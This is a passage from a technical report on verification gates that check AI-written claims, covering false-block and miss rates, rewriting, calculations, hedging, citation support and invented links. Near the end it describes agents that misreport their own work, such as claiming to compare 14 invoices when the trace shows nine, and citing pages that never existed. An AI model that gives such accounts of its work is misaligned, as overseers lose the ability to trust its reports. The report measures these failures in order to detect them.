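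Sections with signs of an error are harder than average, so the 70% does not apply to ordinary text. But *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, cites a vendor's test with a similar gap, in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, but the comparison suggests that the 3.2% for cardiology is more likely too low than too high.

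### Text written from supplied documents

Mulakkayala and colleagues examined a gate that blocks claims much more readily. They used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote from documents or data. People had marked the unsupported passages in these texts. Fixed rules split each text into claims, and the open model Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The gate blocked every claim with a probability below 0.5.

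According to the human labels, 1,549 of the RAGTruth verifier's 2,584 flags were wrong, which gives the false-block rate of 27% calculated earlier. The cardiology pipeline had a false-block rate of about 2%, but it missed about 61% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for the RAGTruth verifier.

Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers report results at several settings, from which the other rates follow.

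| Blocks claims with support probability below | Block precision | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 46% | 19% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 33% | 39% | 9% |

Most blocks were wrong even at the lowest threshold. Block rates also varied by type of text. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate blocked about half of the claims in answers to questions but a third of those in summaries.

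A separate model had selected the 916 texts in the sample by flagging those it classed as faulty among the 2,700 in the test set. Human annotators had marked 81% of the selected texts as faulty, compared with 35% of the whole set. A gate that checked every text would therefore encounter a smaller share of unsupported claims, and its block precision would probably be lower. Its false-block rate could also be lower, because the clean texts in the sample are those that the first model wrongly flagged, and they may be unusually hard to check.

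The selection step also missed 203 faulty texts, which passed unchanged. It selected 78.5% of the faulty texts, and the verifier caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims in those. If the missed texts contain as many unsupported claims on average as the selected ones, the two steps together catch about 67% of unsupported claims. Selecting texts first avoids checking every claim, but under that assumption it raises the miss rate from about 14% to 33%.

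The labels are approximate. Annotators marked stretches of text, and the researchers counted a claim as unsupported if it overlapped any of them. A long, mostly supported claim could count as unsupported because of one word. The error rates exclude another 1,005 claims that the researchers could not match to a position in the text. The gate blocked 430 of these.

### Errors that the first annotators missed

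Some of the 1,549 flags counted as wrong were probably right. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 2,675 texts from the same test set and pick out those where it disagreed with the original labels. Two of the researchers reviewed all 1,546 of these texts and found at least one error in 676 that had none marked, which is nearly 40% of the texts that the original annotators had considered clean.

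One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model's summary gave 100 passengers and 5 crew, an error the original annotators had not marked. Whether other newly marked passages count as unsupported depends more on how strict the reader is. About 39% of the newly marked passages were generalisations that went beyond the source, and 18% were inferences stated as facts.

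From the start, *RAGTruth* (2024) counted information missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it may be true. Because this written rule already covers plausible additions, the gaps come mainly from what annotators overlooked or judged differently.

Nobody has recalculated the gate's error rates with the new labels. If 500 of the 1,549 disputed flags were correct, for example, block precision would be 59% and the false-block rate 20%. The new labels might also reveal errors among the claims that passed, which would raise the miss rate. The original figures show that the gate intervenes often, but not how often it does so without reason.

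Having two people label each item reduces labeling errors but does not eliminate them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 study that built a new benchmark, reports that trained annotators were individually about 77% accurate, and that labels on which two of them agreed were 89% accurate. A gate's decisions could differ from a single annotator's labels on many claims simply because the annotator was wrong.

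### What happens after a block

A false block causes different harm depending on whether the gate deletes the claim or tries to correct it. The table gives fuller results for the three treatments Mulakkayala and colleagues compared on their 916 texts, with the verdicts of the three judge models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

| Treatment | Claims kept (of 7,926) | Text kept | Texts still judged faulty (Qwen, Llama, Gemma) |
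|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,926 | 100% | 94%, 91%, 99% |
| Deletion | 4,912 | 64% | 54%, 65%, 95% |
| Replacement | 5,678 | 75% | 62%, 69%, 96% |
| Rewriting | 6,284 | 80% | 65%, 71%, 98% |

Rewriting can keep the sound part of a claim, as in the earlier example of the arrest date, and it can also correct a detail. One answer referred to the "Default browser" section of a settings page, and the rewrite corrected the name to "Web browser".

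The rewriting model often failed, though. It proposed new versions of 1,686 of the 3,014 blocked claims, and only 913 of those passed the checks, which looked for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source and ran the verifier again. The gate replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642, more than half of the blocked claims.

The gate edited most of the 176 texts that annotators had marked clean. Deletion left 75% of their text on average, and rewriting left 90%. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators had overlooked, but editing can only make a text with no errors worse. Rewriting is clearly milder for such texts. The study did not measure which version readers found more useful, so it remains unclear whether they would prefer fewer errors or more text.

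Unlike deletion, rewriting can turn a correct claim into a wrong one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends counting corrections and newly introduced errors separately. The cardiology study allows separate counts. GPT-5.4 received each refuted claim with the verifier's reason and rewrote the answer to fix it. The pipeline then split the new answer into claims and checked them, for up to three rounds. The table tracks the distinct claims through the final round.

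| Final outcome | True hallucinations (59) | Verifier errors (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into a more cautious claim | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged despite the block | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting fixed 64% of the real errors. But when the verifier had refuted a sound claim, rewriting turned it into an error in one in five cases and weakened it in almost one in four. Overall, rewriting damaged one claim for every two real errors it corrected.

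The damage arises because the rewriting model has to satisfy a mistaken objection. Suppose the gate in the Harlow Freight review rejects the third-quarter total of €48,200 as unsupported by the ledger, only because it appears there as 48200.00. A model told to fix the amount might replace it with 45500.00, the second-quarter total. The verifier finds that number in the ledger and passes the claim, which is now wrong.

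Repeating the check doesn't protect against this, since the loop ends when the verifier stops flagging claims. In the cardiology study, 85–95% of the answers reached that point, depending on the search setting. Getting a second judgment on each refutation before rewriting the answer might help more. When GPT-5.4 re-judged 44 refutations that had led to damage, it did not support 20 of them.

After the last round, the answers still contained 76 refuted claims. Of these, 27 had been correct from the start. The other 49 were errors, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

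The researchers report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, and describe this as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude from the 284 hallucinations found at the first check. That comparison is too favourable. It compares a count of answers with a count of claims, and the final figure includes only errors that the verifier was still refuting at the end. It excludes the estimated 452 errors that the verifier accepted at the first check, about one for every four answers.

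### VERISCORE's verdicts

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VERISCORE to compare models trained to be more factual, and then checked VERISCORE's verdicts. VERISCORE only scores text, but a gate could use the same verdicts to block claims.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models. Two-thirds came from biographies and the rest from answers to general requests for information. For each claim, they saw the sentence it came from and up to ten search results, but not VERISCORE's verdict. They labelled a claim as supported only if the results supported every part of it, including names and dates. If the results did not settle a claim, they counted it as unsupported, as VERISCORE does.

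The researchers agreed on the labels for 203 claims. On these, VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The published percentages imply that it rejected about 81 of the 203 claims, about 28 of them mistakenly. Because it rejected so few claims, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The percentages may overstate the verdicts' accuracy because they leave out claims on which the two readers disagreed, which are probably harder. The readers agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both could label, and VERISCORE agreed with the individual readers on 80% and 75%, so by that standard it was about as reliable as a second person.

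However, the search results nearly always support the claims VERISCORE accepts, but its rejections are much less reliable. In biographies by the untrained model, VERISCORE accepted an average of 12.0 out of 27.6 claims. If the audited percentages held there, 5.5 of the 15.6 rejected claims would be supported, and a gate that blocked every rejected claim would block about a third of all supported claims while letting very few unsupported ones through. This is a rough estimate because the audit covered several models and two kinds of text.

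A check for relevance showed the same pattern. A language model had labeled each claim "relevant" if it helped answer the question and "irrelevant" if it didn't. Where the two readers agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. A gate that also deleted claims labeled "irrelevant" would therefore lose many useful ones.

Both readers judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In one biography of a singer, VERISCORE had extracted bare song titles from a list and marked them as supported. Such items inflate the total when VERISCORE is used for scoring. They mostly just waste searches when it is used as a gate, but if the verifier rejects one, the gate removes that title from the list.

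### The same text, a different result

Amatya and colleagues also ran VERISCORE twice on the same responses, and it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. The lists may differ only in wording or in how finely they split a sentence, and the researchers do not report how many verdicts changed. Still, a gate built this way could block part of a report on one run and pass the same text on the next. Storing the extracted list with the answer would at least let someone see which claims the gate had checked.

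Changing the evidence had a larger effect. The researchers rechecked the biographical claims with the same verifier, using passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the untrained model, the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported, while nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported by the web. For models that wrote full biographies, the verifier reached the same verdict with both sources on 73–76% of claims.

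A designer who limits a gate to one trusted source should therefore expect it to block many more claims, including many that have support elsewhere. The balance of errors also changes. Where the two readers agreed about what the Wikipedia passages showed, the verifier was right about 76% of the claims it accepted and 78% of those it rejected. The 97% figure for accepted claims therefore applies to VERISCORE with web search, not to the same verifier with other evidence.

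A third influence is how the score treats answers with no claims to check. One of the trained models replied so briefly to general requests that its answers contained an average of 0.1 claims. Its VERISCORE precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

### Why the three rates cannot be averaged

The share of correct blocks was 47% in the cardiology study, 40% in the RAGTruth study and 65% in the VERISCORE audit, though each percentage measures something slightly different.

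| | Cardiology | RAGTruth | VERISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim fails when | The passages contradict it | Its support probability is below 0.5 | The search results do not support it |
| The failure is correct if | The claim contradicts the guideline | It overlaps a passage that annotators marked | Two readers agree that support is missing |
| Claims examined | All 606 blocked and 100 passed | 6,921 from texts already considered faulty | 300, balanced by verdict and relevance |
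| Unsupported or wrong claims | About 5% | 17% | Depends on the sampling |
| Correct among failed claims | 47% | 40% | 65% |

The average of the three is 51%, which does not describe any of these systems. Precision alone would not rank them properly either, because it depends on how many errors the text contains. The cardiology verifier looks only slightly more precise than the RAGTruth verifier, but it worked on text with far fewer errors. If it kept its estimated error rates on text with 17% wrong claims, about 78% of its blocks would be correct. It wrongly blocks a much smaller share of correct claims than the RAGTruth verifier, but the tradeoff is that it misses about 61% of the errors.

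The choice of verifier changes the result, even on identical text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search, ran two verifiers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck found no support for 28.8% of them, and a prompted language model found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks. A gate that used MiniCheck would block more than twice as many claims as one that used the language model, but without human labels there is no way to tell which would be more accurate.

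To measure its own gate's false-block and miss rates, a firm has to label samples of both blocked and passed claims, then weight each sample by the number of claims the gate actually blocked or passed. Suppose the cardiology researchers had labelled 100 blocked and 100 passed claims and combined them without weighting. They would have found 53 sound claims among the blocked ones and about 97 among the passed ones, for an apparent false-block rate of 35%. They would also have found 47 errors among the blocked claims and about three among the passed ones, for an apparent miss rate of 6%. With the proper weights, the same labels give a false-block rate of 2% and a miss rate of 61%.

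## Tests on inferences, calculations and judgements

In most of the tests so far, the verifier had to decide whether a source contained a statement. An agent's report also includes calculations, explanations, predictions and recommendations, often in words that appear in no document.

### Five statements in one report

Suppose the agent adds a short note on costs to its review of Harlow Freight. A strict gate passes a claim only if some passage in the files states it. Such a gate would treat the note's five statements as follows.

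| Statement | Evidence it needs | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow billed €48,200 in the third quarter (quoted figure) | The ledger total | Passes |
| That is about 6% more than in the second quarter (calculation) | Both totals, the formula for growth and a rounding rule | Blocks |
| Higher fuel surcharges caused the rise (causal explanation) | Invoice lines showing that surcharges, not volumes or base prices, account for the extra €2,700 | Blocks |
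| The fourth-quarter bill will exceed €51,000 (forecast) | A reason to expect the same growth again, and later the bill itself | Blocks |
| The firm should renegotiate before the contract renews (recommendation) | The renewal terms, the firm's aims and its alternatives | Blocks |

Only the quoted figure passes the check. Blocking the growth rate is a false block, as it was in the original review. The forecast applies the same growth once more, which gives about €51,060, so its arithmetic is also correct. But nothing in the files shows that the growth will continue. The recommendation depends on the contract renewing, which the contract confirms, but no document can establish whether the firm should renegotiate.

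Forecasts and recommendations can be scored once their outcomes are known. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) checked the factual claims in AI-written investment reports against their cited pages, the forecasts against companies' later results, and the buy and sell recommendations against later share prices. After six months, the share price had moved in the recommended direction for 62–77% of the recommendations from four AI agents and 53% of those from a professional firm. The agents' revenue forecasts had roughly twice the firm's error. A gate has to decide before the outcomes are known, so it can check only a forecast's inputs and arithmetic.

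### Separate routes for statements and inferences

Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025), in *HalluTree*, built a verifier for summaries that checks direct statements and inferences in different ways. They tested it as a scoring tool. GPT-4o splits the summary into clauses and sorts them into three classes:

- Extractive claims, which a passage in the source directly supports or refutes.
- Inferential claims, which take reasoning to check.
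- Unverifiable statements, such as opinions and general knowledge that is not about the source's subject. The system drops these without checking them.

Two small models check each extractive claim, which fails only if both reject it. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o lists supporting facts from the source or from elementary background knowledge and judges whether they support the claim. It then writes the reasoning as numbered steps that cite earlier lines, checks the steps one at a time, and corrects its first judgement if it finds a mistake. For example, if a source says that a chemist first synthesised aspirin in 1897, checking the claim that this happened over a century ago also requires the current year and a subtraction.

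The table gives balanced accuracy on five datasets from LLM-AggreFact, and separately on WiCE, where 58% of the claims were inferential.

| Verifier | Average of five | WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| HalluTree with every claim treated as extractive | 67.2 | 80.1 |
| HalluTree with every claim treated as inferential | 72.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| HalluTree with both routes | 74.6 | 83.7 |
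| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 76.1 | 83.0 |

HalluTree beat GPT-4o by two points on average and by nine on WiCE, which suggests that explicit steps help when claims need reasoning. But MiniCheck, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, scored higher than HalluTree on average. HalluTree led MiniCheck by less than a point on WiCE's 358 examples, and a newer model has since scored 87.1 on WiCE.

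Routing the inferential claims in the CNN news summaries as extractive lowered the score by ten points, even though only about 2% of the claims were inferential. Either those few claims contained a large share of the errors, or something besides the routing differed between the runs.

The written steps let a reader see how a verdict was reached, but not always whether it is right. In one example from Oomen and colleagues, the claim is that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The steps confirm that the service ended, then state that the source has no information about the current fleet, and reject the claim. A reader has to search the source again to check the second step.

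They also warn that a misrouted claim may get the wrong verdict. One of the prompts tells the model not to be pedantic and to reject only what is clearly refutable, which probably lets some unsupported inferences through. Another exempts unit conversions and definitions from checking, so a wrong conversion could go undetected.

### Why the right passage is not enough for a ratio

A program can check calculations more exactly than other inferences. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a pipeline that checks and rewrites answers about company filings. Three finance experts labelled the individual claims in its test set of 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Computed claims, such as profit margins, had the highest hallucination rate, at 28.4%. The rate was 22.1% for comparisons, 19.7% for plain numbers and 8.3% for references to regulations.

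An entailment model often fails on computed claims even when it has the right passage. In one of their examples, an answer says that a company's operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points. The evidence gives operating income of $10.8 billion on revenue of $49.1 billion in 2022, and $12.1 billion on $52.3 billion in 2023. The check is

12.1/52.3 − 10.8/49.1 = 23.1% − 22.0% = 1.1 percentage points

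An entailment model has no separate step that selects four numbers, divides twice and subtracts. Neither the correct answer, 1.1, nor the wrong one appears in the passage, so matching words and numbers cannot distinguish them.

Guo and colleagues therefore identify the formula from a library of 47 templates, take the numbers from table cells and recalculate the result. On computed claims, this gave an F1 score of 90.2, compared with 58.4 for FActScore's general method. But on 50 claims whose false values were within 5% of the true ones, the system caught only 71.4%. When it rewrote the margin claim, it gave the improvement as 1.2 points, which is also wrong.

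The recalculation accepts a difference of 0.5% for rounding, which could mean a relative difference or half a percentage point. The exact Harlow growth rate is 5.93%. If the tolerance is relative, "about 6%" fails because it is 1.1% too high. If it is half a percentage point, a wrong claim of 5.5% passes. Rounding the exact result to the precision of the claim would be better, because it accepts 6% and rejects 5.5%.

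*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks an answer against a calculation that doesn't use that answer. A language model proposes what to calculate, but the numbers come from machine-readable tags in the company's filing, and the formula comes from the question, the filing or a registry of definitions. A solver (a program that checks logical and arithmetic constraints) compares the result with the answer. If a number or formula is missing, the system abstains.

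An offline test of this acceptance gate used six answer models and three sets of questions. The gate accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it rejected some correct ones. The counts of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Answers checked | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 600 questions built from filings | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
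| GPT-5.5, 403 questions from TAT-DQA | 282 | 28 | 13 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 600 questions built from filings | 455 | 46 | 92 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 600 questions built from filings | 35 | 73 | 482 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 made only three mistakes on the questions built from filings, so the 28.4% for older models is a poor guide to how often a current model miscalculates. Because there were so few mistakes to catch, only 3 of the gate's 40 blocks were correct (7.5% block precision), even though it blocked just 6% of correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, block precision was 87%, but the gate rejected two-thirds of the correct answers.

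The false blocks that Hall and colleagues describe occurred because the system set up the wrong problem. In one case, it checked a correct figure for the 2025 financial year against data for 2026. In another, it treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation again. A solver does the arithmetic exactly, but it still relies on a language model to interpret the question correctly.

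### Hedged wording

Hedged financial wording caused 52% of FinGround's false positives, which this report calls false blocks. Restated figures, where a filing contains both an original and a revised number, caused another 31%. Guo and colleagues mention hedges such as "approximately" and "roughly", as well as "may" and "could potentially". A verifier needs a rounding rule to check "approximately €48,000". To check "fuel costs may rise", it needs a source that expresses similar doubt, because hardly any evidence could contradict the sentence.

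The opposite error is to drop a hedge that the source contains. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Across the four tasks, the models changed the expressed certainty in 30–49% of sentences on average, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty in 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An agent that repeatedly condenses its own notes could turn a guess into a stated fact in the same way.

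Gates are poor at catching changes in hedging and attribution. *FACTWASH* (2026) reports that its gate for AI rewrites achieved an F1 score of 0.91 for changes in negation on kinds of text it had not been tuned for, but caught only about half of the changes in hedging and attribution. Negation relies on a small set of words, while writers can express doubt or credit a source in many ways. Some words are still useful warnings of overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that overstated scientific claims more often contain words such as "will", "guaranteed" and "completely".

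### Four statuses and three gates

A verifier that returns only "supported" or "unsupported" has no good label for a conclusion that is doubtful but might be defensible. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, use four statuses in a system that helps people review research papers:

- Supported: the evidence covers the whole claim.
- Flawed: the evidence shows an error that no reasonable explanation from the authors would remove.
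- Questioned: there is a specific doubt that the authors might resolve, or the evidence is evenly balanced.
- Unverified: the evidence is too thin for any of the other three.

The system compares claims with other papers, redoes derivations, inspects code and experimental design, and sometimes runs the code. A language model judges whether each check gives sufficient support, and a program assigns the claim's status. The lenient gate requires sufficient support from at least one check, the moderate gate from at least two-thirds of the applicable checks, and the strict gate from all of them.

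| Applicable checks | Lenient | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The moderate and strict gates therefore differ only for claims with at least three applicable checks. At every level, a claim also cannot be labelled Supported if there is an unresolved contradiction or if the evidence supports only a narrower claim.

Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers in which annotators had marked 4,033 claims as supported (sound) and 3,050 as flawed or questioned (faulty). The lenient gate gave the label Supported to 84.7% of the sound claims and 10.4% of the faulty ones. The moderate gate lowered these figures to 77.6% and 6.8%, and the strict gate lowered both further. If only claims labelled Supported reached the reader, moving from the lenient gate to the moderate one would block about 110 more faulty claims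 and about 286 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a faulty claim through does more than 2.6 times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

A language model given the same evidence and the full written rules labelled 12.4% of the faulty claims Supported, compared with 6.8% for the program. The model labelled only 80.9% of the sound claims Supported, and it did worse than the lenient gate on both measures.

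A conclusion can be wrong even when its numbers are correct. One paper in the test said that one component contributed most to the quality of its generated city scenes. But in the paper's own experiment, removing that component worsened the quality score by 4.49, while removing another worsened it by 15.38. A verifier that only looked for the two numbers would find both and miss the error.

### What people count as supported

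People also disagree about inferences, which limits how accurately a verifier can be measured on them. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The studies used two slightly different statistics, so only large differences are meaningful.

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which of two texts sounds more certain (Belem and colleagues) | 0.25 |
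| Interpretations of customer calls, without a guideline (Shin and colleagues) | 0.28 |
| The same task with a guideline | 0.58 |
| Status of claims in research papers (Yue and colleagues) | 0.76 |
| Claims about company filings (Guo and colleagues) | 0.83 |

In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied claims such as why a customer chose an insurance plan. Under their guideline, annotators check the concrete words first, then words for feelings or preferences, and finally relations such as cause. Agreement reached 0.82 only after they removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way. They count 53 such claims about relations and 31 about sentiment. One of these claims concerned a customer who was moving house and said they were happy with the new plan's coverage. Some annotators accepted that the coverage was the reason for the choice, while others thought the move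 was more likely. Readers could disagree in the same way about the explanation of Harlow's higher bill.

People also disagree about whether a statement can be checked at all. In *VISTA* (2025), which tests a method for checking conversations, annotators disagreed with the original dataset labels on 26.4% of turns. In 86.7% of those cases, they considered a turn unverifiable that the dataset had marked as verifiable.

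People agree far more when they know which passage to check a claim against. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators received 50 claims together with the passages that the original labels were based on, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. The sample was small, and sharing the passage removes any disagreement about which evidence to use.

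Some of a verifier's apparent errors may also be cases where people disagree. Finance experts relabelled 200 of FinGround's examples and disagreed with GPT-4o on 12. Five of those involved hedged wording and four involved restated figures, which were also the two main causes of the system's false blocks.

### Three policies

A designer can block every inference that the evidence does not state. Each verdict then rests on a passage the reader can look up, and the gate avoids causal interpretations that people disagree about. An auditor who only wants the facts might prefer this. But the policy removes most of the Harlow note and leaves the reader to do the division unchecked. GPT-5.5 gave 597 correct answers and three wrong ones on the questions built from filings, so blocking all its calculations would also remove about 200 correct results for every error.

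Another policy allows an inference if the evidence supports its premises and the answer shows the step. This suits calculations, because a program can repeat them and a reader can follow them. It is riskier for claims about causes. Harlow's surcharges and total bill may both have risen, but the bill could have risen because the firm shipped more goods. The gate has to check that the conclusion follows from the premises, not just that the answer shows reasoning.

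The premises shown may also be incomplete. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) used a solver to check 1,305 reasoning steps written by people and found that 230 (18%) did not follow from the premises they cited. But 191 of those followed once the solver had all the premises in the problem. A gate that blocked every incomplete step would therefore block many sound conclusions. In *VeriCoT* (2025), a language model repairs such steps by looking for the missing premise in the context or in common sense and discarding any candidate that contradicts what is already established. A premise that passes this check can still be false, so the answer should show which premises came from the model.

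The third policy labels judgements and exempts them from blocking. No passage could prove that the firm should renegotiate, so blocking the advice as "unsupported" would remove what the user asked for without finding a mistake. With a label, the reader at least knows that the gate has not checked the advice. The main objection is that factual claims can then pass as opinions. The agent could write "In our view, Harlow is the cheapest carrier on the route", and a gate that exempts opinions might pass the claim that it blocked before. It might also pass "Harlow's repeated overcharging makes renegotiation sensible" as advice, although the sentence includes the factual claim that Harlow has repeatedly overcharged.

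To close this loophole, the gate has to extract the factual parts of a judgement and exempt only the rest, much as Claimify keeps the checkable part of a mixed sentence. Whether Harlow is the cheapest carrier is a factual question, however the agent phrases it. The disagreements in *VISTA* suggest that some statements will still be hard to classify.

The policies can also be combined, because the statements in the Harlow note need different treatment. The growth rate can pass with its formula. The explanation should go back to the agent for the invoice lines, since just adding "may" would reward hedging. The forecast can become a conditional calculation that the bill will reach about €51,060 if it grows at the same rate again. The recommendation can pass with a label once the gate has confirmed that the contract renews. None of these studies compares the three policies on the same reports,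 so it is unclear how many errors a combination would let through.

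## Measurements on agents: cited reports and accounts of work done

An agent's report mixes claims about the world with claims about the agent's own work, and the two need different evidence. If the agent reviewing Harlow Freight writes that the contract runs until 30 June 2027, a verifier can check the contract. The firm's files can't show whether the agent compared all 14 invoices with the price list, as it claims, so the verifier has to check the trace, which records only nine comparisons. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which classifies the errors of agents in industrial workflows, has a separate category for references to an observation or result that never occurred. A verifier needs the trace to detect these errors.

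### Cited pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, scored the citations in research reports by 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. A parser then paired each cited sentence with its link, and each pair went through three tests:

- Link: does the page open?
- Relevance: is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
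- Support: does the page back the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

A language model judged relevance and support, and the researchers calibrated its support verdicts by reviewing 50–100 of them. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
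| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Every model scored lowest on support, which measures whether the cited page backs the claim. Among the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, support ranged from 39% to 77%, although at least 94% of their links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would therefore usually find nothing wrong.

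A failed sentence may still be true, because the test also fails a sentence when the page doesn't mention its claim or the judge is uncertain. The parser applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some sentences may fail because they were checked against a page that was never meant to support them.

Onweller and colleagues then changed the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the share of cited sentences that passed the support test.

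| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, while the link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Deeper searches may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

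The decline changes what a gate can achieve. The verifier from the earlier calculation catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly blocks 5% of supported ones. On GPT-5.4's reports with two tool calls, 83% of its blocks would be correct, and about 3% of the claims it let through would be unsupported. With 150 calls, 99% of its blocks would be correct, but it would let through only a quarter of the claims, and a third of those would be unsupported. Conformal filtering could lower that share, but it left many answers empty in the tests on searching agents described earlier.

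### Links to pages that never existed

A gate can first check whether the cited page exists, which takes less work than checking the claim against it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 links from ten models and agents released in 2025 or earlier. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the link as invented if it didn't.

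Depending on the system, 5–18% of links failed and 3–13% appeared to be invented. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. But the test included only two such agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. A real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which pushes the figures up, although Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative.

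In another test, three models could call the link check as a live tool while answering 435 questions and replace any links that failed. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A gate that removes dead links automatically wouldn't depend on the model to act on the warning.

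The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links in the final answers, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or only blocked. If a gate treated every unclassified link as dead, most of its blocks would therefore be wrong. A link check may find very little in newer models' answers. In Onweller and colleagues' test, only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, but more than half of its cited sentences lacked support.

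### Tracing a wrong sentence to its origin

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner outlines the report, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which agent introduced an error. The method starts with a sentence in the final report that isn't supported by the sources it cites, and compares that sentence with what the orchestrator received.

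1. The method looks for passages in the orchestrator's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator hallucinated.
2. It removes the input passages that have no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
3. It checks whether the sentence carries the citations of the passages it relies on. If not, the orchestrator dropped some or all of them.
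4. If the sentence passes, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems on 20 research questions.

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors by origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
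| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, chapter writer 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

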